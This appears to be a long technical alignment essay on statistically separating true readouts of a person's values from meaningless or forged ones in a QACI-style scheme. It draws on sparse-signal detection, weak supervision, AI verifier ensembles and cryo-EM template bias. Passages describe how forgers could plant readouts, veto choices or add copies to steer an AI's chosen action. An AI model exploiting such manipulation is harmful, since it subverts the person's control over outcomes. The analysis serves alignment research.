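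The smaller the true readouts' share of the weight, the stricter the rule has to be. A rule that allows disagreement from a share α of the weight can approve an action that the person would reject, because the true readouts may be in that share. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates and one true readout, even a requirement of 99.9% agreement is too weak, since the one candidate that disagrees could be the true readout, so the rule has to require unanimity.

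Requiring unanimous approval may leave very few actions to choose from. If each of the 1,000 candidates independently approves half of all actions, a given action has a 1 in 2^1000 chance of being approved by all of them, so we should expect about one action to pass out of 2^1000.

Forgers can also use their planted readouts' vetoes strategically. If the person's scoring function approves anything better than doing nothing, the forgers can block every action except one that barely helps the person and is excellent for the forgers. The person is still safer than under averaging, where the forgers could outvote them. A stricter standard of approval would protect the person further, but the forgers could respond by blocking everything.

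The rule also needs a cutoff, because an unrestricted pool will contain some program that objects to any given action. If the cutoff is above the weight of the true readouts, the person loses their veto. If it is far below, the rule admits so many other candidates that no action is likely to pass. To set the cutoff, the designers would need to know roughly how much weight the true readouts hold, and QACI gives them no way to measure that.

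## Telling that true readouts exist without knowing which they are

To set a cutoff for unanimous approval, the designers of a scheme like QACI would need to know whether the pool contains any true readouts. Statisticians have worked out when data are sufficient to determine this. This task, detection, is one of three that people tend to lump together as "recovering" a signal. The other two are identification, which is telling which readouts are true, and acting on them, which is choosing the action they favour.

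Suppose a pool holds a million readouts, 251 of them true, and the person has recorded which action is better in eight test pairs. The true readouts match all eight verdicts. A meaningless readout is equivalent to a coin flip on each pair, so it has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight. About 3,900 meaningless readouts will therefore have perfect records, with a standard deviation of 62. The person would count about 4,150 perfect records in total, four standard deviations more than expected if every readout were meaningless. That is strong evidence that some readouts are true, but only about one perfect record in 17 belongs to a true readout. With 16 test pairs, only about 15 meaningless readouts would have perfect records, and nearly all the readouts with perfect records would be true.

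### Rare and weak signals

*Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies a version of this problem in which individual scores are less clear-cut. One of its examples is the first days of a bioweapon attack, when a few reporting sites see slightly more of some symptom but no single site looks alarming.

Their model is called a sparse mixture. Each of n items has a score, which for a readout could be its number of matches with the person's verdicts, rescaled so that meaningless readouts average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of meaningless readouts follow a normal distribution. A small fraction of the readouts are true, and their scores follow the same distribution shifted upwards by μ, where

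true fraction = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r × ln n)

A larger β makes true readouts rarer, and a larger r makes them stand out more. When r is 1, a typical true readout scores about as high as the highest of n meaningless ones. If n is a million and β is 0.6, there are 251 true readouts.

Testing whether the average of all the scores is above zero is unlikely to reveal the true readouts. With a shift of 3, the 251 true readouts add about 750 to the total, which is only 0.75 of the total's standard deviation of 1,000. In general, the excess is n^(1/2 − β) × μ standard deviations. When β is above 1/2, the first factor shrinks faster than μ grows as n increases, so in this model a larger pool makes the average less informative. Donoho and Jin prove that Fisher's method, which combines tests by adding the logarithms of their p-values, fails in the same range. Arias-Castro and Wang (2013), in *Distribution-Free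 Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, simulated this case with a million scores and 251 true effects, and found that a test based on the average had little power.

Counting only the high scores works much better and can detect a signal that is lost in the average of the same data. Among a million meaningless readouts, about 32 score above 4, with a standard deviation of 5.6. With a shift of 3, about 40 true readouts also score above 4. The total is then 72, which is seven standard deviations more than expected from meaningless readouts alone.

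### Higher criticism

The best threshold depends on how rare and how strong the true readouts are, which nobody knows beforehand. Donoho and Jin solve this by trying every threshold. The idea comes from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should produce 12.5.

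Tukey's "higher criticism" turns this comparison into a score. Donoho and Jin take the largest value of that score over a range of significance levels p:

HC = maximum over p of √n × (F(p) − p) ÷ √(p(1 − p))

Here F(p) is the fraction of readouts that score above the threshold a meaningless readout exceeds with probability p. The formula gives the excess at each threshold in standard deviations. For Tukey's psychologist, it is −0.43 at p = 0.05. Donoho and Jin recommend leaving out values of p below 1/n, where a single lucky score can produce a huge result.

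The method was tested on simulated pools of a million scores, 1,000 of which had a shift of about 2.04. The table shows the model's predictions at several thresholds.

| Threshold | Meaningless scores above it | True scores above it | Excess (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,000 | 850 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 22,700 | 514 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 167 | 4.5 |
| 3.5 | 232 | 72 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 32 | 25 | 4.4 |
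| 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

True scores are most common at 2.04, but meaningless scores are still plentiful there, so the best evidence lies higher. Raising the threshold removes meaningless scores faster than true ones, until too few true ones are left to count. Donoho and Jin prove that in large pools the best threshold is twice the shift when r is below 1/4. For stronger signals it is near √(2 ln n), because meaningless scores rarely go higher. In the simulations, higher criticism clearly separated the pools with true effects from those without.

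### Where detection and identification begin

If the true readouts are too rare or too weak, no test can detect them. For β between 1/2 and 3/4, detection becomes possible when r exceeds β − 1/2. For β above 3/4, r has to exceed (1 − √(1 − β))². Yuri Ingster found this boundary in the 1990s, using a test that requires knowing β and r. Donoho and Jin showed that higher criticism reaches the same boundary without needing either value. When β is above 3/4, checking whether the highest score is unusually high also reaches the boundary in theory.

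Identification requires a much larger shift. Donoho and Jin's diagram includes an "estimable" region, where the individual effects can be estimated as well as detected. This region begins at r = β, according to Klaus and Strimmer's *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) and Jin and Ke's *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (2014). Below that boundary, any method of picking out the true items makes about as many mistakes as there are true items, so it does no better than declaring every item meaningless. *Optimality of Graphlet Screening in High Dimensional Variable Selection* (2012) points out that the estimable region combines two cases, finding almost all the true items and finding every one without error. Finding every one without error requires r to exceed (1 + √(1 − β))².

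For a million readouts with β at 0.6, the three boundaries are far apart.

| Task | Smallest r | Smallest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that true readouts are present | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Identify most of them | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Identify all of them without error | 2.66 | 8.6 |

The figure of 4.1 follows from the odds against a randomly chosen readout being true, which are about 4,000 to 1. A score equal to the shift is exp(μ²/2) times as likely to come from a true readout as from a meaningless one, and this factor reaches 4,000 when μ is 4.07. With a smaller shift, a readout with the score of a typical true one is still more likely to be meaningless than true. When the shift is 3, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes picks out about 36 readouts, of which 26 are true. It misses the other 225 true ones, so it makes 235 mistakes, only slightly fewer than the 251 it would make by picking none.

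Klaus and Strimmer's version of the identification condition, μ ≥ √(−2 ln ε), depends only on ε, the fraction of readouts that are true. Enlarging the pool while keeping ε the same therefore makes detection easier but not identification. In a pool of ten million, the detection boundary falls from 1.7 to 0.7, while the identification boundary stays at 4.1. Above the detection boundary, one can also estimate ε.

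These boundaries hold in the limit of large n, and for a million readouts the detection boundary understates the shift needed. With 251 true readouts, the best threshold gives an excess of only 1.1 standard deviations at a shift of 2, and 3.1 at a shift of 2.5. In simulations in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), higher criticism had to reach about 3.3 to keep false alarms to 5%, so reliable detection would need a shift closer to 3 than to 1.7. The 2004 paper gives a more extreme example, in which β is 1/2 and r is 0.05, well above the boundary. Even ten billion scores then give an expected excess of only 2.3, less than the 2.5 that higher criticism typically reaches by chance.

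### What the test needs to know

Detection requires a score of how true each readout is, and QACI doesn't supply one. A program's weight can't serve as this score because it measures simplicity. The strength of the program's preferences can't either, because a garbage function can return 0 or 1 as easily as the person can. The person could record test verdicts, as in the example, but a forger who knows the verdicts can plant readouts that match them. Even a successful test would leave the cutoff for unanimous approval uncertain. Because the test can count each readout once, a small effective number doesn't limit it, but the test also doesn't reveal how much weight the true readouts hold.

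The test also depends on knowing how often meaningless readouts match a verdict. If they match each one with a probability of 50.5% instead of 50%, about 4,230 of a million will match all eight, which is more than the coin-flippers and the 251 true readouts produced together. The test would then give a false positive on a pool with no true readouts.

In their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to a comparison of two types of leukaemia across 3,571 genes. The theoretical distribution for inactive genes often fits such data badly, so they rescaled the scores using the average and spread across all the genes, which can help when almost every gene is inactive. Assuming that the rescaled scores were normal, the probability of getting such a high result by chance was about 0.00005. Shuffling the data 1,000 times gave an estimate of about 0.01. Both figures suggest a real signal,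 but they differ by a factor of 200 because the exact shape of the tail can't be inferred from the bulk of the scores.

Arias-Castro and Wang assume only that the distribution is symmetric around zero. Their test sorts the scores by distance from zero and checks whether the most extreme ones are mostly positive. In theory it reaches the same detection boundary, and in the simulations with 251 true effects it did only slightly worse than higher criticism. But it requires all the true effects to have the same sign, and Arias-Castro and Wang don't know of an equally good test for effects of both signs.

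Higher criticism also works with distributions other than the normal, provided they are known. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derive the detection boundary for a wide range of distributions and show that higher criticism still reaches it. They also let the true effects vary in strength. With normal noise, the boundary then depends on the strongest effects, so a few very accurate readouts could be enough for detection even if many others are only slightly true. Chan (2023), in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting*, found that ordinary higher criticism is not optimal when some items have much more data than others, but becomes optimal if one also repeats it on only the items with enough data. This would matter if some readouts gave verdicts on many test pairs and others on only a few.

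Independence is harder to replace. Jin and Ke describe a version of higher criticism for correlated noise that reaches the same detection boundary as before, but it works only if the correlations are known and each item is directly linked to only a few others. A bias shared by the whole pool violates the second condition.

No correction of this kind helps if a small group of meaningless readouts does well for a reason unrelated to the person's values. Suppose 251 meaningless readouts always favour the shorter action, and the person happened to prefer the shorter action in all eight test pairs. Those readouts would produce the same excess as 251 true ones. The test detects a group that behaves differently from the rest, and only the choice of test pairs connects that group to the person's values.

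### From detection to action

Higher criticism returns one number for the whole pool, computed from the readouts' records on the test pairs. That number would be the same whether all 251 true readouts scored action A or action B higher in a new decision, so detection alone gives an AI no reason to choose either action.

The individual scores are more useful, even when they are too weak to identify the true readouts. Suppose the true readouts favour A in the new decision and each meaningless readout is equally likely to favour either option. If the whole pool votes, A wins only 60% of the time. If only readouts with a score above 4 vote and the shift is 3, about 40 true readouts and 32 meaningless ones remain, and A almost always wins. With a shift of 2 and a threshold of 3.5, about 17 true readouts remain among 233 meaningless ones, but A still wins 86% of the time.

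Donoho and Jin's 2015 review describes the same effect in classification, where a program learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into two groups. When useful features are rare and weak, the best selection can consist almost entirely of useless ones, because a stricter selection would lose too many useful ones. In the leukaemia data, higher criticism selected 54 genes using 38 labelled patients. A simple rule based on those genes then classified 33 of 34 new patients correctly. The labels were needed to learn which type of leukaemia a high reading of each gene indicated.

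When an AI chooses between only two actions, as with two diagnoses, the meaningless readouts are unlikely to outvote the true ones by chance. That becomes much more likely when it chooses among 2^1000 actions. If each meaningless readout approves or rejects every action by a coin flip, some bad action will almost certainly be approved by all 233 meaningless readouts, which outvote the 17 true ones. The selection with a shift of 3 would still reject such an action, because its 40 true readouts outnumber its 32 meaningless ones. So with this many actions, the scores have to be good enough to select a group in which true readouts are the majority, not just good enough to make the true readouts detectable.

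## Weighting readouts by their agreement

Higher criticism compares every readout with verdicts that a person has recorded, but readouts can also be compared with each other, which requires no verdicts. If two sources make independent errors and neither is systematically wrong, they can agree more often than chance only if both track the right answers to some extent. Weak supervision is a family of statistical methods that use this fact to estimate each source's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, then give the more reliable sources more weight.

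### Reliability without an answer key

The idea goes back to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 studied how to classify patients when several clinicians had labelled the same cases and nobody knew the right labels. Their model describes each clinician by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the clinician gives each label to patients of each true type. One clinician might label 90% of sick patients as sick, but also label 30% of healthy patients as sick.

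Someone with the right labels could fill in these tables by counting, then use them to calculate the most probable label for each patient. Dawid and Skene had neither the labels nor the tables, so their method alternates between estimating the two. It starts from a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates the tables from it. It then uses the tables to improve the labels, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. This procedure is called expectation maximisation, or EM. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) points out that its results depend heavily on the starting guess.

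Yes-or-no questions allow a shortcut that needs no guess. Let a source's reliability, a, be twice its accuracy minus 1, so a coin-flipper has a reliability of 0, a perfect source 1 and an always-wrong source −1. Let c₁₂ be the share of questions on which sources 1 and 2 agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent and don't depend on which answer is right, then c₁₂ = a₁ × a₂. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, use a version of this rule that also covers questions with more than two answers.

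With three sources, c₁₂ × c₁₃ equals a₁² × a₂ × a₃. Dividing by c₂₃, which is a₂ × a₃, leaves a₁², so

a₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ ÷ c₂₃)

Suppose c₁₂ is 0.24, c₁₃ is 0.12 and c₂₃ is 0.08, so the three pairs agree on 62%, 56% and 54% of the questions. The formula gives source 1 a reliability of 0.6, and the matching formulas give the other two 0.4 and 0.2. These reliabilities correspond to accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, which we calculated without knowing any of the right answers.

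The best way to combine such sources is a weighted vote in which a source with accuracy p has weight ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Here the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. Source 1 outweighs the other two together, so the best rule is to follow source 1 alone, which is right 80% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right 78.8% of the time.

These estimates are sensitive to sampling error. With 1,000 questions, each agreement figure has a standard error of about 0.03, so c₂₃ could easily come out at 0.05 or 0.11 instead of 0.08. The estimate of a₁ would then be 0.76 or 0.51.

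Shared errors do more damage, because asking more questions doesn't remove them. If sources 2 and 3 have some errors in common, and this raises c₂₃ from 0.08 to 0.18, the formulas give reliabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. They now rank source 2 above source 1, the best source. The agreement figures can't reveal this mistake, since three reliabilities can fit all three figures exactly. Four sources have six agreement figures, so an error that only two of them share can make the figures inconsistent with each other. A bias that all the sources share would still go undetected, as it does in an ensemble of reward models.

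Data programming, which Alexander Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies weak supervision to sources that people write as short programs. To build a spam filter, an expert might write one rule that flags messages with many links and another that clears messages from known contacts. The method estimates each rule's accuracy from the agreements and disagreements between rules, and combines their votes into a probability for each message. Those probabilities serve as training labels for a classifier. An expert can also rewrite a rule that works badly. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is harder when the sources are ready-made AI models.

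### When weighting beats a majority vote

Karger and colleagues worked out how much data this kind of weighting needs. In their simplest model, each worker is either a "hammer", who is always right, or a "spammer", who flips a coin. The quality of the crowd, q, is the share of hammers. In a more general crowd, q is the average of a², where a is a worker's reliability.

Their algorithm starts with random weights that are positive on average and takes a weighted vote on every question. It then reweights each worker by how well their answers match those votes, and repeats. When scoring a worker, it leaves that worker's answers out of the votes so that workers can't raise their weight by agreeing with themselves.

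Whether the repetition helps depends on the number of answers per question, ℓ, and the number of questions per worker, r. Weighting improves on a majority vote when

(ℓ − 1) × (r − 1) × q² > 1

More answers per question make the votes more accurate, and more questions per worker provide more evidence about each worker, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Well above the threshold, the number of answers needed per question is proportional to 1/q, while a majority vote can need a number proportional to 1/q². If 1% of the workers are hammers, that is roughly 100 answers per question compared with 10,000, ignoring constants. Below the threshold, Karger and colleagues found that each repetition made the results worse, so it was better to stop after the first round, which is essentially a majority vote. EM and other methods behaved similarly.

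In a simulation with 1,000 questions and 30% hammers, where ℓ and r were equal, the formula gave a threshold of 4.3 answers per question, and the algorithm began to beat the majority vote at 5. The prediction was less accurate for real people. Karger and colleagues asked 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 50 questions about which of two colours looked more like a third. They estimated q at about 0.175, which gives a threshold of about 5, but the algorithm did not begin to beat the majority vote until about 8.

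### Twenty true readouts among ten thousand

Suppose that 10,000 readouts each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether one action is better than another. A small number of the readouts are true and have an accuracy of 70%, and the rest give random answers. If every readout gets one vote, each true readout adds 0.4 votes to the correct answer's lead on average, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 100 votes. The average lead therefore equals the standard deviation of the noise when there are about 250 true readouts.

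Weighting can work with far fewer true readouts. The average squared reliability, q, is 0.16k ÷ 10,000, and Karger and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about 20 true readouts. Their proof assumes that each worker answers only a small fraction of the questions, so this threshold is worth checking another way.

The agreement matrix has a row and a column for every readout, and each entry is the agreement c between one pair. Its leading eigenvector gives each readout a weight, such that the products of pairs of weights come as close as possible to the matrix entries, up to an overall scale. If the readouts' errors are independent, these weights should be roughly proportional to the readouts' reliabilities. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) use this eigenvector to combine classifiers in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, and call the result a spectral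 meta-learner.

But a pool of pure coin-flippers has a leading eigenvector too. Some of them agree by luck, and some list of weights always fits those lucky agreements best. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, calculated how strong a real pattern has to be to stand out from this. If we treat each readout's 1,000 answers as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, coin-flippers scatter equally in every direction, with a variance of 1. The true readouts all lean towards the list of right answers, which raises the variance in that one direction to

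1 + 0.16k × 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1 + 0.016k

The pattern stands out if this exceeds 1 + √(dimensions ÷ points), which here is 1 + √0.1, or 1.316. That requires k above 19.8, so the two calculations agree. When k is lower, the largest eigenvalue is the same as it would be if every readout were random.

Baik and colleagues proved their result for normally distributed complex numbers and conjectured that the threshold is the same for real ones. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, cover real numbers as well, and derive how closely the leading eigenvector follows the signal. For this pool, the squared correlation between the weighted votes and the right answers is

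1 − 0.1 × (1 + s) ÷ (s × (s + 0.1)), where s = 0.016k

With 40 true readouts, this comes to 0.65, and the weighted vote is right on about 92% of questions. The table compares it with a plain vote, assuming we know which way round to read the result. The figures are approximate, especially near the threshold, because the formula describes very large tables and yes-or-no answers aren't normally distributed.

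| True readouts among 10,000 | Plain vote is right | Weighted vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 50% |
| 20 | 53% | 55% |
| 30 | 55% | 83% |
| 40 | 56% | 92% |
| 100 | 66% | 99.9% |
| 250 | 84% | practically always |

With 40 true readouts, a true readout's weight is about ten times the typical size of a meaningless readout's weight. This difference is large enough to identify the true readouts, and a second vote among only the 40 readouts with the largest weights would be right on 99.7% of the questions.

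The threshold also falls as the number of questions grows. Quadrupling the questions to 4,000 would halve the number of true readouts needed to about 10, without anyone having to supply the answers.

The threshold applies to the leading eigenvector, and another method might do better when true readouts are very rare. Two true readouts agree on 58% of the questions on average, which is five standard deviations above chance. Among the 50 million pairs in the pool, about ten pairs of random readouts would agree at least that often by luck. A pool with only 15 true readouts would contain about 50 pairs of true readouts that agree at least that often, all within one tightly connected group, while the lucky pairs would be scattered.

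### Thirty copies outweigh forty true readouts

This method depends on the meaningless readouts being independent. Suppose that 30 of them give identical random answers. A group's eigenvalue is 1 plus the number of other members times the average agreement between members. For 40 true readouts with an average agreement of 0.16, it is 1 + 39 × 0.16, or about 7.2. For the 30 identical readouts, it is 1 + 29 × 1, or 30. The leading eigenvector therefore gives its large weights to the identical readouts, and the weighted vote is right only half the time.

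Eight copies would be enough to overtake the 40 true readouts. Any group with an eigenvalue above about 4.2 stands out from the noise in this pool, so five copies would look like a real signal even if the pool contained no true readouts.

The 30 copies would barely affect a plain vote, raising the noise from about 100 votes to about 104. Weighting by agreement makes this kind of error much worse because it gives more weight to readouts that agree, whether or not their answers are true.

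In the example with 30 copies, the true readouts would still be detectable because they would dominate the second eigenvector. A vote with that eigenvector's weights would be right on about 92% of the questions. But the agreement matrix alone can't be used to tell that the second eigenvector is the right one. A trusted check could settle it, since the second eigenvector's answers would match about nine of ten trusted verdicts and the first's would match about five. Parisi and colleagues also analysed how a "cartel" of classifiers changes the leading eigenvectors.

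In QACI, copies would turn up without anyone planting them, because adding an instruction that does nothing to a program produces a longer program with the same output. The true readouts would have copies too, because many location programs lead to the same answer from the person. Weighting by agreement would then favour the answer whose copies had the most total weight. Having the most weight is easier than outweighing all the noise combined. A person's answer with 0.1% of the weight could win if every group of garbage functions that score actions similarly had less. Nobody has shown that this holds for QACI, and a forger could plant enough copies to outweigh the person's answer.

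The agreement matrix also doesn't determine the sign of the weights. Even when the leading eigenvector belongs to the true readouts, reversing every weight fits the matrix equally well. Karger and colleagues explain why no method can avoid this. If every right answer were reversed, and every worker with accuracy p had accuracy 1 − p instead, the workers would give exactly the same answers.

Karger and colleagues therefore assume that workers are, on average, right more often than not. They also suggest defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say, which makes sense for a question about colours but not for a pool in which nearly every readout is meaningless. A few trusted verdicts would be enough to determine the sign. In the example with 40 true readouts and no copies, the weighted vote is right on 92% of the questions if its sign is correct and wrong on 92% if its sign is flipped,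 so choosing the sign that matches at least two of three trusted verdicts would be correct 98% of the time.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) sorts workers into two groups by their patterns of agreement, but it too needs either one trusted worker or an assumption that most workers are honest to tell which group is which.

### Combining weak AI verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested weak supervision on a more practical problem, picking a correct response from a language model's many attempts. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 responses to each question in four benchmarks covering maths, science and general knowledge. Then 33 open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, scored every response. Some of these verifiers were reward models, and others were language models that judged each response right or wrong. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to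 37.5 percentage points.

The Weaver system turns every score into a yes or a no and drops verifiers that give nearly every response the same verdict. It then looks for the error rates that best reproduce how often each pair of verifiers agrees. This extends the three-source formula to many sources and allows a verifier to be better at recognising right responses than wrong ones. Weaver uses the error rates to calculate how likely each response is to be correct, and picks the most likely one.

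On average, Weaver picked a correct response to 87.7% of the questions. Taking the first response gave 68.4%, and taking the most common answer gave 72.2%. The highest possible score was 91.9%, because none of the 100 responses to each remaining question was correct.

The weights' share of the improvement is harder to determine. A plain average of ten reward models scored only 69.1%, but those ten came from the top of a public leaderboard, so comparing that score with Weaver's changes the verifiers as well as the weights. With the same verifiers, Weaver beat a plain average by 2.4 to 10.1 points. The advantage was less consistent with smaller models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted curves of accuracy against the number of responses, and on two of the four benchmarks the plain average's curve levelled off slightly higher than Weaver's.

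Combining different verifiers helped more than using the same one repeatedly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best single reward model picked a correct response 58.4% of the time. Running it five times with different prompts lowered this to 55.3%, while combining the five most accurate reward models raised it to 64.1%. The gains shrank as more verifiers were added, which the researchers attribute to biases the verifiers share on hard questions.

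Removing poor verifiers also raised accuracy, even though the method is supposed to give them little weight. Weaver averaged 79.4% when it kept every verifier and 85.2% when it dropped those that accepted or rejected too many answers. Nearly all of this gain came from GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%. When a verifier gives almost the same verdict every time, its reliability is hard to estimate, and its errors make the other estimates less stable.

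*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) favours using a small number of labels to calibrate every judge rather than to choose a smaller panel. In principle, a judge that answers at random does no harm once its weight is zero, but it takes enough data to establish that the weight should be zero.

Weaver's error estimates assume that verifiers make independent errors, but measurements of other AI judges have found correlated errors. Two newer methods drop this assumption. *CARE* (2026) models hidden influences that affect all the judges, such as a preference for long or formal answers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges that share prompts or fail in similar ways. Even with these methods, agreement alone can't show which pattern reflects quality.

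Weaver needs a small amount of labelled data to estimate what share of responses are correct and to decide which scores count as a yes. With a standard cutoff of 0.5 and no tuning, it averaged 79.0%. Labels for 1% of the questions raised this to 84.5%, and labels for 5% raised it to 87.5%. Labelling more than 5% made no further difference. One percent is 5 to 10 questions, but each has 100 responses, so it provides at least 500 labelled examples.

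Agreement between verifiers replaced a large amount of labelling. With labels for 1% of the questions, Weaver scored 90.4% on the maths benchmark, while logistic regression, a standard way of learning weights from labelled examples, scored 70.5%. On GPQA Diamond, Weaver scored 67.1% and logistic regression scored 55.9%.

However, Weaver started with a much better pool than 40 true readouts among 10,000. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had already used labelled training questions to exclude reward models that ranked responses no better than chance. They also note that weak supervision commonly assumes that most sources are better than random, because otherwise more than one set of error rates can fit the same agreements.

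## Apparent signals that the search itself creates

A search for true readouts can add the pattern that people hope to find, so a pool with no true readouts can still seem to contain some. The thirty identical copies that weighting by agreement promoted did share their answers, but microscopists have learned that a search can produce a clear picture even from images that have nothing in common.

### Einstein from noise

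The standard demonstration uses a photograph of Albert Einstein and many images of random noise. A computer shifts each noise image to the position where it best matches the photograph, then averages the shifted images. The average resembles Einstein, even though none of the noise images contains a face and their average should be a uniform grey. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with Helen Saibil, reproduces a figure in which the face emerges from 1,000 noise images.

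The cause is easier to see with a simpler template, a photograph of 1,000 pixels in which only one is bright. Aligning each noise image to this template puts the image's brightest pixel on that spot. The brightest of 1,000 random pixels is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, like the luckiest of 1,000 equally good actions. After averaging 10,000 aligned images, the spot is still 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the random variation in every other pixel has shrunk to 0.01 standard deviations.

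A face is a more complicated template. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026), in *Einstein from Noise*, analyse it with the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. The phases largely determine the edges and outlines. Balanov and colleagues prove that the phases of the average converge to those of the template, and that the squared error falls as 1/M, where M is the number of noise images. For a large template with d values and no dominant wave, it is roughly

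squared phase error ≈ 1 ÷ (4 × M × |X|² × ln d)

where |X| is the magnitude of the wave in the template, scaled so that the squared magnitudes add up to one. If a template has 10,000 values and all its waves are equally strong, the typical phase error is about 30 degrees with 1,000 noise images and 3 degrees with 100,000. Collecting more data therefore makes the illusion sharper.

The magnitudes don't necessarily converge to the template's, so the result resembles Einstein but isn't an exact copy. The effect doesn't depend on a special kind of noise. With uniform or Poisson noise, the phase errors stopped shrinking when the template had only 8 values, but they shrank at the predicted rate when it had 1,024. Even where the phases don't converge, the average stays positively correlated with the template.

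### The dispute over an HIV structure

This problem became a public controversy in cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which researchers use to work out the shapes of molecules from images of them frozen in a thin layer of ice. The variance of the noise in a single image is usually 20 to 200 times that of the signal, so researchers average up to a million images. They often use a template to find and align the molecules.

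In 2013, Youdong Mao and colleagues published a structure for the protein spike that HIV uses to attach to human cells. Richard Henderson, Marin van Heel and Sriram Subramaniam each published criticisms, and Mao and two co-authors published a defence. According to Balanov and colleagues, the main question was whether the images contained informative data or only noise. Van Heel showed that random noise could produce similar results.

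Grant's *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work* reports that three papers by other teams in late October found similar structures, with three helices around a central spike. Mao's model had a cavity at the centre instead, and some scientists called for a retraction. The disagreement is strong evidence against the model, but it doesn't prove that template bias caused the error.

The critics also worried that selecting images with a template could create structure. *Structure from Noise* (2025) distinguishes this bias from the one caused by aligning images. Suppose a program cuts random noise into patches and keeps those whose match with a template is more than three standard deviations above average. About one patch in 740 passes. The average of these patches contains the template at a strength of 3.3 standard deviations, while patterns unrelated to the template average out. Selection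 can therefore reproduce the template more faithfully than alignment does.

Mao and Joseph Sodroski, a coauthor on the disputed structure, later worked on a safeguard. *Robustness of signal detection in cryo-electron microscopy via a bi-objective-function approach* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that picks candidate images with a template, then aligns them by a different statistical criterion, starting from a featureless blob. The alignment does not necessarily inherit the template's bias. But the method became unreliable when the signal-to-noise ratio fell to about 0.005, the lower end of the usual range for cryo-EM.

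### A weak signal barely changes the illusion

*Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) extends the analysis from pure noise, an extreme case, to data that contain a faint signal. It also extends the analysis to rotations. The template is a cloud of points, and each observation has the same number of points in random positions. A computer rotates or reflects each observation to match the template as closely as possible, then averages the results.

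On average, the outcome is the template, stretched or squeezed along its main axes. In one simulation, the template was a Mickey Mouse head made of 4,000 points, and the head became visible after about 10,000 observations of pure noise. It also appeared when each observation was missing one of the three dimensions, as in a flat microscope image. The number of observations needed to reach a given resemblance to the template grew in proportion to the number of points.

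Adding a real signal changes the average surprisingly little. If the template has at least as many dimensions as each observation, the change is proportional to the square of the signal's strength, so a signal a tenth as strong has a hundredth of the effect. This is because reversing the sign of an observation also reverses the fitted rotation, and the two reversals cancel. A signal and its opposite therefore change the average by the same amount, so the change can't be directly proportional to the signal. A researcher can't conclude from a stable picture resembling the template that the data agree with it, since the data may contain a different signal.

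### Recovering a real signal without aligning it

Faint signals are recoverable, but they require far more data. In multi-reference alignment, every observation contains the same signal, shifted by an unknown amount and buried in noise. If the shifts were known, the number of observations needed would grow as 1/SNR, where SNR is the ratio of the signal's average power to the noise variance. When the shifts are unknown, the number must grow faster than 1/SNR³. Lowering the SNR from 0.01 to 0.001 then multiplies the data needed by at least about a thousand, compared with ten if the shifts were known.

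The cube comes from a method that avoids alignment. It multiplies three values at fixed distances from each other and averages the product over every position in the observation. Shifting the observation doesn't change this average. Products of two values would reveal only the strength of each wave, without the phase information that products of three contain. The signal contributes to a triple product in proportion to SNR^(3/2), and averaging n observations reduces the noise to about 1/√n, so the signal exceeds the noise when n is larger than 1/SNR³.

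Many laboratories instead use expectation maximisation, the method that Dawid and Skene applied to clinicians. The computer starts from a template and calculates how probable each shift of each observation is. It then averages all the shifted versions, weighted by those probabilities, to produce the next template. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026, first released in 2025) show in *Expectation-Maximization for Low-SNR Multi-Reference Alignment* that, even when the starting template is close to the true signal, reaching a fixed accuracy takes on the order of 1/SNR² rounds. If the SNR is 0.01, that is about 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

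A starting template that is far from the truth influences the result for many rounds. When the starting template is faint compared with the noise, changing it substantially takes at least on the order of 1/SNR rounds. If the data are unlimited and pure noise, the template's phases never change, and its magnitudes shrink slowly towards zero. By Balanov and colleagues' formula, a wave with a starting magnitude of 1 still has a magnitude of 0.07 after 100 rounds.

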